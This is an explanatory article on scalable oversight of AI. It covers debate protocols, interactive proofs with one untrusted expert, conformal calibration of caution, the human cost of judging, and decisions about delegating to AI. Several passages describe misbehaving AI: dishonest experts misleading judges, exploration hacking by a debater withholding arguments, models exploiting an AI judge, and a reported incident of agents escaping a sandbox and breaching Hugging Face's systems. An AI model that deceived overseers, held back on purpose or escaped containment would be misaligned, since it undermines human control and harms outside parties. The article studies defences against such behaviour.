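The theorem's conditions are also much stricter than its conclusion. If ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels, Alice must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly on all but about one question in 25,600. Her arguments must be sturdy enough just as often. To rely on the 95% figure, a designer would have to show that the experts are this reliable on a realistic set of questions.

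The theorem also assumes that the players reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it and chooses the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees the opponent's move before choosing can always win, but needs a different reply to each move. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a good reply that takes only moderately more computation. No single reply has to work against all of her strategies, so Bob may need a new one whenever Alice changes how she argues.

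Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the reply exists by starting with crude estimates for Bob and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a fairly small program for Bob exists, but not that training would find one. Three of the current authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, caused by the way that version defined stability.

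### Correct on each question

In the July 2026 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed that an average-case analysis was necessary. By October, four of the six had found a way to avoid it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, describes a protocol that handles the same class of problems and gives a guarantee for each question.

1. Alice states her answer, splits it into smaller claims, and says which of them are true.
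2. Bob calculates how fragile her argument is. If the fragility ρ exceeds a limit that the designer has set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, and Alice has to defend what she said about it in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides the last claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her, and otherwise Bob wins.

Li and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a social science paper written by an AI. The paper's statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it, which means at least 50 of them. Alice claims that 66 do, or two thirds. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. Bob checks one of the 66 at random, and his chance of picking a false one is at least 17/66, or about 26%, which Li and colleagues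 round to 1/4. The fragility, ρ, is the reciprocal of this chance, or about 4.

| Papers Alice says support her | Fewest false claims if her conclusion is false | Chance that Bob picks a false one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

If Alice claims only 50 papers, a single false claim overturns her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. With the limit set at 4, she loses immediately. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments at every step should not fail when one judgment changes.

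The same idea works for other ways of combining evidence. Bob gives each smaller claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He keeps the sum of the weights, ρ, as small as possible, then picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false claims have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 claims has a weight of 1/17.

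Mathematicians call ρ the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, and it is highest when every step has to be right. A proof with 99 essential steps has a ρ of 99, so picking steps at random offers no advantage over checking them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

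Obfuscation no longer works because Bob only needs to know how Alice's claims support the conclusion, not which of them are false. In the prime-number example, Alice's argument depends on all ten ranges being free of factors, so its ρ is 10. This exceeds a limit of 4, so the argument fails without anyone having to look for the factor.

The limit also excludes some true answers. Suppose 60 of the 99 papers support the assumption. An honest Alice can't win with this argument, because its ρ is 5.5. She can't win by denying the assumption either, because she would have to claim that at least 66 papers fail to support it, and only 39 do. Unless she finds a sturdier argument, the protocol accepts neither answer. So the protocol protects against false answers on every question, but an honest expert can be sure of winning only on questions where they can find a sturdy argument.

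### How many runs, and who does the work

The judge may be unable to tell whether a paper is sound just by reading it, so Alice may have to split that claim as well. If her original answer is false, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of following the falsehood at each level. With three levels, he exposes her with probability at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64.

An honest Alice never loses a run, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. A majority vote would not work, because the chance that a false answer loses a given run may be only 1/64. The chance that a false answer survives all n runs is at most (63/64)^n, which falls below 5% at n = 191. A full check of an argument with 99 claims at each of three levels would require about 970,000 judgments. The share of judgments saved grows as the argument gets deeper, but so does the number of runs, which reaches about 3 million at ten levels.

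As Li and colleagues describe the protocol, each run that reaches the last level ends with one human judgment, so 191 runs could require 191 judgments. Elsewhere they describe the same quantity as the debaters' complexity, and in proving that no protocol can do much better, they treat Bob and the judge as a single checker. They don't settle how the two should share the work. Perhaps Bob could search using his own predictions of human judgments and show the judge only a run that ends in a false claim, but the guarantee would then depend on those predictions.

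The rule that one loss is enough also assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge gets 1% of the final claims wrong at random, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs. The judge could tolerate a few losses, but would need more runs to tell random mistakes from lies. Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with, because Alice decides how to split the claims and can lead the debate towards questions that the judge reliably gets wrong.

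Li and colleagues call honesty a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. This is exactly true for Alice, provided she has a sturdy argument, because an honest defence then wins every run, but it is only approximately true for Bob. He may have only a 1/64 chance of exposing a lie in a single run, and would do better if he happened to know where the lie was and went straight to it. Over 191 runs, this knowledge could improve his chances by at most 5 percentage points.

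Bob can use the same method however Alice argues, so he doesn't have to find a new reply each time she changes her strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than with prover-estimator debate. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no training experiments.

### Why the number of runs cannot fall much further

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If every step of an argument has a fragility of at least ρ, and the argument has d levels, then any checker whose chance of error is at most e needs at least

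(1 − 2e) × ρ^d

human judgments. For a 5% chance of error, a ρ of 4 and three levels, the minimum is 58. The protocol's 191 is a little over three times as many. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see Alice's whole argument from the start.

The one-level example of the 99 papers shows why. If Alice's 66 claims are all true, her conclusion is true. If 17 of them are false, her conclusion may be false, and those 17 could be any of the 66. A checker who looks at only one or two papers will often find nothing wrong even when 17 claims are false, so they can't reliably tell the two cases apart.

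The bound assumes that the final claims are all different, since a judge who faces the same question 99 times needs to answer it only once. More importantly, it assumes that the only way to learn anything about a human judgment is to ask for it. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theory on debate assumes this too. Some classical proof methods are more powerful because they use the code of the computation they are checking. Applying them here would require the equivalent of code for human judgment, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would be enough to improve on the bound.

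### Guarantees with a single expert

Debate needs two experts of similar ability, at least one of whom has a reason to be truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say these assumptions may be unrealistic and ask what a judge can verify with one untrusted expert. Their work builds on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and has only a small probability of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does.

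Computer scientists have known since around 1990 that a single prover can convince a weak verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. But the method for doing this doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle, such as a person's judgment. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed in 2025 that no method works for all such computations. If the conclusion depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all.

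Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the questions to those with a *robust* computation, meaning that the conclusion stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgments it relies on change. In one of their protocols, the expert lists every such judgment and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents later changes. The expert then proves that these judgments lead to the conclusion, and the verifier checks a few random entries with a person.

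Suppose the conclusion would stay the same if any 10% of the judgments were changed. If the conclusion is false, more than 10% of the judgments must be wrong. The chance that 20 random checks miss all the wrong ones is at most 0.9^20, or about 12%, whether there are a thousand judgments or a million. This error comes from the protocol's randomness, so repeating the checks reduces it. Three rounds of 20 checks bring it down to about 0.2%.

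This guarantee covers every question that has a robust computation, and every strategy by an expert who lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. Other versions cover experts with unlimited computing power but need more communication. If the oracle is a database that the designer can encode as a suitable polynomial, a single check is enough, because two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point. Human judgment, however, has no known structure of this kind.

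The verifier must start with a complete description of the computation, which is a practical obstacle. A patient who doesn't know how to get from medical facts to a decision about surgery has no such description. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the tasks that nobody knows how to do. Li and colleagues' debate protocol requires less, because the parties only have to agree on how to combine the answers at each step, and Alice can supply the steps as the debate goes on.

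Chen and colleagues suggest that designers could make more tasks robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would help with random mistakes but not with mistakes that everyone shares. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested which realistic tasks are robust.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also constructs interactive proofs for robust computations. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) considers an expert who sends a single written proof that anyone can check without asking questions. In this setting, if the verifier consults the oracle far less often than the computation did, the chance of accepting a false claim cannot be negligible, even when the computation is robust.

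### When the person checking makes mistakes

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc allow for human error. A person questions one language model about a claim and carries out each check, possibly making mistakes. They reject the claim if a check fails and accept it after enough checks have passed. Whatever the model says, the guarantee limits the chance of accepting each false claim, not just the average over questions.

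Suppose a false claim would fail at least a quarter of the possible checks, and the person carries out each check correctly at least 90% of the time. The chance that a false claim passes one random check is then at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.25, or 77.5%. If the person accepts a claim only when it passes 12 random checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is below 5%. But a true claim must also pass all 12, so even if the model answers every question well, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only 0.9^12, or 28%. If the person is right 99% of the time, 11 checks are enough, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim rises to about 90%.

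These numbers have to hold no matter how the model behaves. A person who is right on 90% of ordinary checks may do much worse when a model chooses its answers to confuse them, and the theorem doesn't apply unless the designer can rule out such a drop. The designer must also show that a false claim would fail enough of the checks. In the paper's example, a conference schedule with one conflict may violate only one of its many requirements, so each random check provides little evidence.

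### Guarantees based on past results

A designer who cannot analyse a task in this way can use data instead. The usual method is to collect past questions with known answers and use them to set a threshold for trusting the expert, so that few accepted answers are wrong. Statistical theory then gives an upper bound on the error rate for new questions from the same source. As Zhang and colleagues point out, such guarantees depend on how well the past data represent later use, and good average performance can hide systematic failures. The guarantees are especially weak against an untrusted expert, who may behave well while the designer collects the data and differently afterwards.

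Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a method called conformal decision theory, which doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. An AI agent proposes actions, and weaker overseers score how far each one departs from a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A number λ determines how heavily these departures count against an action. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adjusts its caution:

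new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

Here η (eta) is the size of the adjustment. With η at 1 and a target of 5%, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action. Adding up the changes over T decisions gives

average loss = target + (final λ − initial λ) / (η × T)

If λ rises far enough, the system always takes the cautious default and the losses stop, so λ cannot keep rising. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero or is negative. If λ can rise by at most 10, the average loss is at most 6% over 1,000 decisions and 5.01% over 100,000.

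This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. But it limits only the average loss within the sequence, so it doesn't protect the ten large decisions. In experiments on software tasks, Overman and Bayati found that weaker overseers could restrain a stronger agent with harmful aims, and that the rate of violations stayed close to the target.

The method requires a default that is actually safe and a way to observe the loss after each action. A patient can usually decline eye surgery, but the system cannot use the loss to adjust its caution until the outcome is clear.

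## Counting what the protocol costs

Guaranteeing a result for every question can take a great deal of work. Li and colleagues' debate protocol needs 191 runs to settle one question when the argument has three levels, and few judges could manage that for 1,000 decisions. A success criterion therefore needs to limit the work a protocol requires. A single total for that work is not enough, because different people do it at different times.

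| Cost | What it covers | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's time | Reading arguments, asking questions, making checks | Whenever a person judges |
| Experts' computation | Producing arguments and looking for errors in the other side's | Every run, with or without a human judge |
| Training | Computing power and human verdicts used to teach the experts | Mostly once per model |
| Lost quality | Right answers that a trusted expert would have given and the judge misses | Every decision |

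In the invented example, the judge spends ten minutes per decision under the protocol and two with a trusted expert. The extra eight minutes add up to about 133 hours over 1,000 decisions. The judge gets 840 of those decisions right, 60 fewer than the truthful expert would have. Anyone who knows that their expert is truthful should follow the advice without the protocol.

The protocol is for people who don't know this, and its value depends on what they would otherwise do. The table assumes that each alternative takes two minutes per decision.

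| Alternative | Right answers | Gain from the protocol | Extra time per right answer gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a truthful expert | 900 | −60 | no gain |
| Judge alone | 600 | +240 | 33 minutes |
| Follow an expert who is wrong half the time | 500 | +340 | 24 minutes |

Whether the protocol is worth 33 minutes depends on the stakes. Suppose the accuracy figures are the same for large and small decisions. Using the protocol on the ten large decisions takes 80 extra minutes and gains an average of 2,400 units over the judge alone. Using it on the other 990 takes 132 extra hours and gains about 238 units. An hour spent on the large decisions gains about 1,000 times as much, so a judge who can tell the two kinds apart should have a separate time limit for each.

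### Pricing and capping the judge's time

The 0.05 that Michael and colleagues deducted for each extra round put an explicit price on the judge's time:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who reports even odds immediately scores −1. Suppose further rounds would make the judge 84% confident, and that the judge is right 84% of the time when that confident. The expected score before deductions for the extra rounds would then be about −0.63, an improvement of 0.37, so the judge could take up to seven extra rounds and still expect a higher score after deductions.

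Judges of human debates gained an average of 0.09 points per round before deductions, more than the 0.05 deducted for each round. In human consultancies, and whenever GPT-4 was the expert, they gained 0.01 or less per round. Judges still continued for an average of 4.0 rounds in human consultancies, compared with 2.7 in human debates. Michael and colleagues deducted points for length only from the judge, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise have tried to lose quickly.

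Judges also stopped too soon. In 25% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had decided after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round or increasing the reward for being right. A penalty per round that suits small decisions will also be too high for large ones. If the penalty is 0.05 of the value of a decision worth one unit, it should be 0.00005 of the value of a decision worth 1,000.

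Other researchers capped the length of the exchange. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater three turns of up to 100 words to keep human judges attentive, and Jiang and colleagues fixed the number of turns at five. A cap makes the time per decision predictable, but the judge spends as long on an easy question as on a hard one. Capping the exchange also doesn't limit the number of judges. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven, and a panel of seven spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 decisions would use about 1,170 hours of human time.

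Some parts of a protocol may add work without improving the verdict, as rebuttals did in the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions between rounds also had no significant effect on accuracy, so the researchers left questions out. They did not study whether rebuttals are useful in training, where rebuttals might discourage a critic from making flawed objections that a reply would expose.

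A cheaper system can also decide which answers a person needs to review. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), an AI auditor screens every answer. The judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge reviews 5% of the other 900, the judge reviews about 145 answers. At ten minutes each, this takes about 24 hours, compared with 167 for all 1,000.

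To correct for the sampling, each verdict on an unflagged answer counts 20 times. The resulting average is an unbiased estimate only of what the judge would have said about every answer. According to the paper, error rates can also drift as the AI systems adapt. The risk for any single decision remains high because a wrong answer that the auditor misses has a 95% chance of escaping review.

### Checking one step of a long argument

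Screening reduces how many answers a person reviews, while doubly-efficient debate reduces how much of each answer they have to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced this kind of debate in 2023 in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, using the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive.

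Under the protocol, the honest expert needs little more computing power than solving the problem would take, even if the opponent has unlimited power. The judge does much less work than either expert.

1. Alice writes out her whole argument, step by step. Where a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob works through the same steps and points to one that he says is wrong.
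3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person if it is a matter of judgment. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong given the steps before it, and an honest Bob can find that step by doing the work himself. If every step is correct, there is no error for him to find. For an argument with T steps, each expert needs computing time proportional to about T log T, where the logarithm accounts for tracking the current position. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

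The experts can also devise the plan themselves. If someone asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, Alice would propose a way to find out, justify it and carry it out. Bob may then dispute any step of the justification or the work. This covers many useful tasks, as long as the argument is short enough to write out and a person with enough time could check all of it.

The paper also assumes that the experts can predict human judgments very accurately. This keeps the demand on people's time low, because only the judge consults real people, and only during training. When people use the trained system, Alice and Bob still debate, but the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If people spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 training debates and then use the system for a million decisions, the human time averages 0.6 seconds per decision. Both experts must still run for every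 decision, and the user depends on Bob to keep objecting when no person is checking.

Protocols with one expert don't need to run Bob, but they still require rounds of interaction and computation by the verifier. The cryptographic version of Chen and colleagues' one-expert protocol takes a fixed number of rounds, and the verifier's computation doesn't grow with the number of human judgments in the argument. Their version for experts with unlimited computing power lacks both advantages.

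### When human judgments vary

People often disagree, so one person's answer may not settle whether a step is correct. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras handle this with a second protocol in which Alice states, at each step, the probability that a person would say yes.

In the caffeine example, Alice has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and she says there is a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in a particular study. The two experts, Alice and Bob, then generate a random number together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. If Alice picks 0.7 and Bob picks 0.6, the result is 0.3. This is below 0.75, so the argument continues as if a person had found a flaw. Neither expert can control the result as long as the other picks at random.

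If Bob thinks the 75% figure is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share of them who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the final result.

A small error in each probability could still add up to a large error in the conclusion, so the theorem needs a stability condition. It uses a number K such that

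change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any human judgment

Suppose a conclusion holds only if people say yes to all of 100 questions, and each gets a yes with probability 99.9%. The conclusion then holds with probability 90.5%. If the probability of each yes falls to 99.8%, the conclusion's probability falls to 81.9%. A change of 0.1 percentage points in each judgment changes the conclusion's probability by 8.6 points, so K is at least 86. If the conclusion instead depended on one of the 100 questions chosen at random, the same change would lower its probability by 0.1 points, and K would be about 1.

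The number of human judgments grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort on long arguments only if K grows more slowly than √T. With 10,000 steps, √T is 100, so the first argument's K of 86 would save almost no effort, even if we ignore constants.

The constants are large. When K is 1, the judge has to test Alice's probability to within about 0.17 percentage points, and the protocol as printed requires roughly 20 million human answers to the one disputed question. An ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 answers for a margin of error that small. Someone could instead carry out the whole argument once, asking one person at each step that needs human judgment. The protocol takes less human effort only if the argument has more than 20 million such steps.

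With that effort, the honest expert wins with a probability of at least 60%. Raising this to 95% would take a majority vote over about 65 runs. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how the required effort grows than about how much any current project would need. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes a version that a computer has checked in the proof language Lean. This version uses different constants and counts only requests for judgments as time. The check confirms that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but people's judgments may not satisfy the stability condition.

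### Counting the bits the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) defines a question's *debate query complexity* as the fewest bits a judge can read and still reach the right answer, whatever the dishonest expert does. The count includes bits read from both the transcript and the data the question is about.

The result is easiest to see for a circuit, which is a network of gates that each combine two bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. For a circuit of any size, the judge needs to read at most

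log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits

A circuit with 2^20 gates (about a million) needs at most 23. The proof uses cross-examination, the same method of writing everything out and disputing one step.

1. Alice, who claims that the circuit outputs 0, writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob, who claims that it outputs 1, gives the address of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. With 2^20 gates, an address takes 20 bits.
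3. The judge reads the address, then reads Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs, which takes 3 more bits.
4. Bob wins if the three values break the gate's rule. He also wins if he points to the final gate and Alice has written 1 there, since that concedes the argument. Otherwise Alice wins.

A false result always leaves at least one gate that breaks its rule. For example, a circuit might compute (a AND b) OR (c AND d), where a, b and d are 1 and c is 0. The first AND gate outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the correct result is 1. To claim 0, Alice could record both AND gates correctly and write 0 for the final OR gate. Bob would then point to that gate, because 1 OR 0 is not 0. Alice could instead write 0 for the first AND gate, which makes the final gate look right, but Bob would then point to the first AND gate, because 1 AND 1 is not 0.

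The same method covers every question that efficient debate can decide. The experts first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out each step of the computation that the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake. The judge checks only that step. The judge's work grows as O(log n), where n is the number of bits in the question's data.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question about a million bits of data takes "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. But O(log n) leaves out a constant. If the judge's original computation has n² steps, the method requires the judge to read about 43 bits, and if it has n³, about 63. Twenty is closer to the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the data, because the judge must then be able to reach all of them. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can reach only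 about a million places in the data and transcript combined. Choosing at random which bits to read would lower the minimum by at most three bits.

It would be hard to prove that an efficiently solvable problem needs many more bits than this. Proving that such a problem needs log₂(n) + 6 bits would also prove that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved so far for such a problem is about 5n gates.

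### What the bit count leaves out

The theorem assumes that both experts have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false gate. When Bob has to search at random, as in Li and colleagues' protocol, the number of human judgments grows exponentially with the number of levels in the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound still holds when the experts have limited computing power.

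The measure also doesn't count what the experts write. In the circuit example, Alice writes about a million bits and the judge reads 23. The paper's general limit on the length of a debate doubles with every bit the judge reads, so it is about 8 million rounds for 23 bits and 9 trillion for 43. Some questions need less writing. If no path through the circuit passes through more than 25 gates, the experts can take turns choosing which input to follow back from the final gate. The judge then reads at most 26 bits, and the transcript is no longer than the path.

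More importantly, making a judgment is much harder than reading a bit. Anyone can check an AND gate, but a specialist may need several hours to decide whether a study has a serious flaw, and may still get it wrong, even though Alice's answer is a single bit. A limit on human judges' work should therefore specify how many judgments they may make and how long each one may take. It is also unknown how questions about human values would affect the number of bits, and whether debates between real language models show the same logarithmic growth.

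### Whether developers would use it

Even if a protocol stays within its cost limit, developers may prefer to trust the expert. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness into two parts. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI for.

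Hubinger argues that a proposal must be both safe and competitive. Doing nothing is safe in that it cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but it leaves the world as it would have been anyway, and so does a safe protocol that nobody uses.

The invented example shows how counting the judge's time can lead a team to reject a useful protocol. Suppose the expert gives 900 right answers if it is honest and 500 if it has learned to mislead, while the protocol gives 840 in either case. Counting only right answers, the protocol is worth using if the chance of a misleading expert is above 15%. If an hour of the judge's time is worth as much as one right answer, the protocol's extra 133 hours raise that threshold to about 48%. A team that puts the chance at 30% would therefore use the protocol if it counted only right answers, but not if it also counted the judge's time. The team has even less reason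 to use the protocol if outsiders would suffer most of the harm from bad advice.

Hubinger thought training with debate might be fairly competitive, because programs trained by playing against themselves had done well at Go and at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. But those games don't need a human to decide who won. When a person judges each debate, developers can collect much less training data, so the model has to learn more from each debate. They could train another model to predict the judge's verdicts, but Hubinger warns that this could create new safety and competitiveness problems. For example, the experts could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, much as the model trained by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues learned to exploit its AI judge.

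Debate has a theoretical advantage on performance. With cross-examination, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince an efficient judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE. Hubinger accepts that this may make little practical difference, since no real model is arbitrarily strong. The result concerns which problems debate can decide, so it also doesn't show that debate's answers will be as good or as fast as those of an expert whom people simply trust.

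But the cost developers will accept can change. Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness already allows a team with a longer lead to spend more. If rivals agreed to use the same protocol, or a law required it, each could pay for it without falling behind the others. Drug companies run expensive clinical trials partly because regulators won't approve a new drug without them. Hubinger mentions global coordination against building advanced AI, but doesn't include it in the comparison of proposals.

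Such a rule would have to require more than time spent on review. A company could record ten minutes of human review for every decision and still approve whatever the expert said. Inspectors would need evidence that the reviews catch false answers, such as results on questions whose answers the inspectors know and the company doesn't. Coordination also wouldn't help if there were too few qualified people. A law could make every developer pay for 133 hours of a judge's time, but it couldn't produce 20 million informed answers about one disputed step.

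## Matching the criterion to the use

How strong a guarantee is worth seeking depends on how the judge will use the verdict. One wrong verdict does little harm among thousands used to train an AI model, but it may do great harm if it approves an irreversible action. The relevant comparison also depends on the use. Someone training a model wants true answers to score better than false ones, while someone deciding whether to consult the model needs to know what they would lose without it.

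### Scoring answers during training

In training, the protocol works if the truth earns a better score than a lie. The agent score difference measures this only on average, so a designer should also ask how common the questions are on which lying pays. The criterion could be:

on at least a share 1 − ε of the questions that arise, score for the true answer > score for the best false answer the expert can find

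This is an average-case guarantee, and it may be enough if the stakes are low and training continues. Suppose a lie scores best on 20 of every 1,000 questions, and each question is worth one unit. A model that has learned to maximise its score will get those 20 wrong, losing an average of 0.02 units per question. More training won't reduce this loss, because the training teaches the model to lie on those questions.

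Christiano's low-stakes bound, under which the loss per decision shrinks towards zero, assumes a perfect way of scoring answers. With an imperfect one, the designer has to add ε times the number of decisions to the bound. In the earlier example with a retraining delay of 100 decisions, the bound allowed a loss of 1 million units over 100 million decisions. A 2% rate of rewarded lies (ε = 0.02) would add 2 million units.

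The argument also assumes that the model learns whatever the scores reward. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) discuss how exploration hacking could break this assumption. A debater might never try a strong counterargument, in order to keep it hidden from people, so training would never reinforce it. The scoring rule could then favour honesty on every question without making the model honest.

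Buhl and colleagues therefore want evidence that the model is not passing up much higher scores, but they don't yet know how to get it reliably. One of their ideas is to keep training the critic while holding the other model fixed. If the other model still scores about as well, its strategy was probably close to the best available. But the test would mislead if the critic was also holding back.

The questions in training must also resemble those that arise later. In the scheme Buhl and colleagues sketch, the model's answers and actions still go through debate after deployment, and developers regularly retrain it on the results. Oversight then requires continuing work for as long as anyone uses the model.

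### Accepting one irreversible action

Suppose an expert proposes an action that would gain 1,000 units if it is sound and lose 50,000 if it is not, while refusing it would change nothing. The judge should accept only if the probability that the action is sound is above 50,000/51,000, or about 98%.

The judge needs the probability that the protocol is right about the particular action proposed. Being right on 99% of decisions doesn't provide this, because the expert chooses which action to propose. If the protocol misses the flaw in 1% of harmful proposals, an expert who can recognise those proposals can always offer one of them. A bound on regret doesn't help either, because it allows a few large losses as long as many later decisions go well.

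The judge therefore needs either a guarantee that holds for each question, whatever strategy the expert uses, or permission to refuse. Li and colleagues' debate protocol allows a form of refusal by accepting neither answer when the available arguments are too fragile.

Buhl and colleagues propose an extra check for important outputs. In their example, an AI agent does research in an offline datacentre and sends out a paper. Developers train a "checker" to debate whether the paper is accurate, run the debate n times, and use the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose a false paper passes each debate 20% of the time. If the debates are independent, it has about a 0.03% chance of passing all five when n is 5. An accurate paper that passes each debate 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing all five, so this safer check also rejects some good work.

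Repeating a check doesn't help if the checker always overlooks the same kind of false claim. Buhl and colleagues would train the checker until it stops improving and again require evidence that it isn't holding back, so this safeguard depends on the same unsolved problem as the original training.

Refusing must also be safe, which it isn't for a patient with a burst appendix. When neither choice is safe, the judge has to compare the expected losses.

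Agents that use tools can face irreversible decisions even during testing or training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reports that in September, a model in training reached the live internet. Retraining can't undo a breach like the one at Hugging Face, so developers can't assume that such agents are in a low-stakes setting.

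### Deciding whether to delegate

Someone deciding whether to use an expert at all should compare relying on the expert with what they would do otherwise. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies when a person should let an AI decide for them. The person doesn't know exactly what the AI believes or wants, but can assign probabilities to the possibilities.

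If a person and the AI share the same values, letting the AI make every decision requires what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust. This means that whenever the person learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least t, the person must also expect it to be at least t. If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter. A person who learned exactly what the AI believed and wanted would have to agree with it about which of any two actions was better. Otherwise, they would disagree about some decision, and the person would do better to make that decision themselves.

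Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and may be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The person believes that the AI knows whether it will rain but is underconfident, so it says 60% when rain is certain and 40% when rain is impossible. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, the AI accepts the bet only when it will rain. At a price of 0.5, this gains 0.25 on average, while the person alone would break even. At prices below 0.4 or above 0.6, the AI chooses as the person would. Delegating these bets is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and sometimes better.

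The person still disagrees with the AI about some bets. When the AI forecasts 60% and the price is 0.9, the AI refuses the bet, but a person who knows how often the AI's 60% forecasts come true would accept it. The person would do even better to ask for the AI's forecast and then decide, which is a reason to treat an expert as an adviser when there is time.

Another example separates the cost of misalignment from the value of delegating. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, with equal probability, and Alice must decide whether to open it. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it closed. Bob can rule out one amount that isn't in the box before deciding, but he values gains and losses by their square roots, while Alice cares about the average dollar amount. The averages below assume that Bob leaves the box closed when he has no preference.

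| Who decides | Alice's average gain per box |
|---|---|
| Alice alone | $0 |
| Bob, using his own preferences | $22.92 |
| Bob, using Alice's preferences | $29.17 |

Bob's preferences cost Alice $6.25 per box compared with a fully aligned adviser, but she still gains $22.92 compared with deciding alone, so she should hire him for any fee below $22.92. Herrmann and colleagues set the fee at $50 and conclude that she should still delegate, but their calculation seems to leave out the fee, which would make her about $27 per box worse off than deciding alone.

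They also consider an agent's *reach*, meaning the decisions available to it. In their example, Alice can choose among three boxes and Bob among the same three plus two better ones. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob gains an average of 1.90 units per box and Alice gains 0.67. Greater reach can also do harm, since an AI with more tools may get into situations a person would have avoided. A comparison with a truthful expert on a fixed list of questions would miss both effects.

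These results depend on reliable probabilities for the AI's beliefs and values, which a judge facing an untrusted expert may not have. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) needs less information. In it, a designer decides how much information about patients to reveal to an AI adviser that predicts who needs a treatment. The adviser is either fully aligned with the designer or wants the exact opposite, and the designer doesn't know which.

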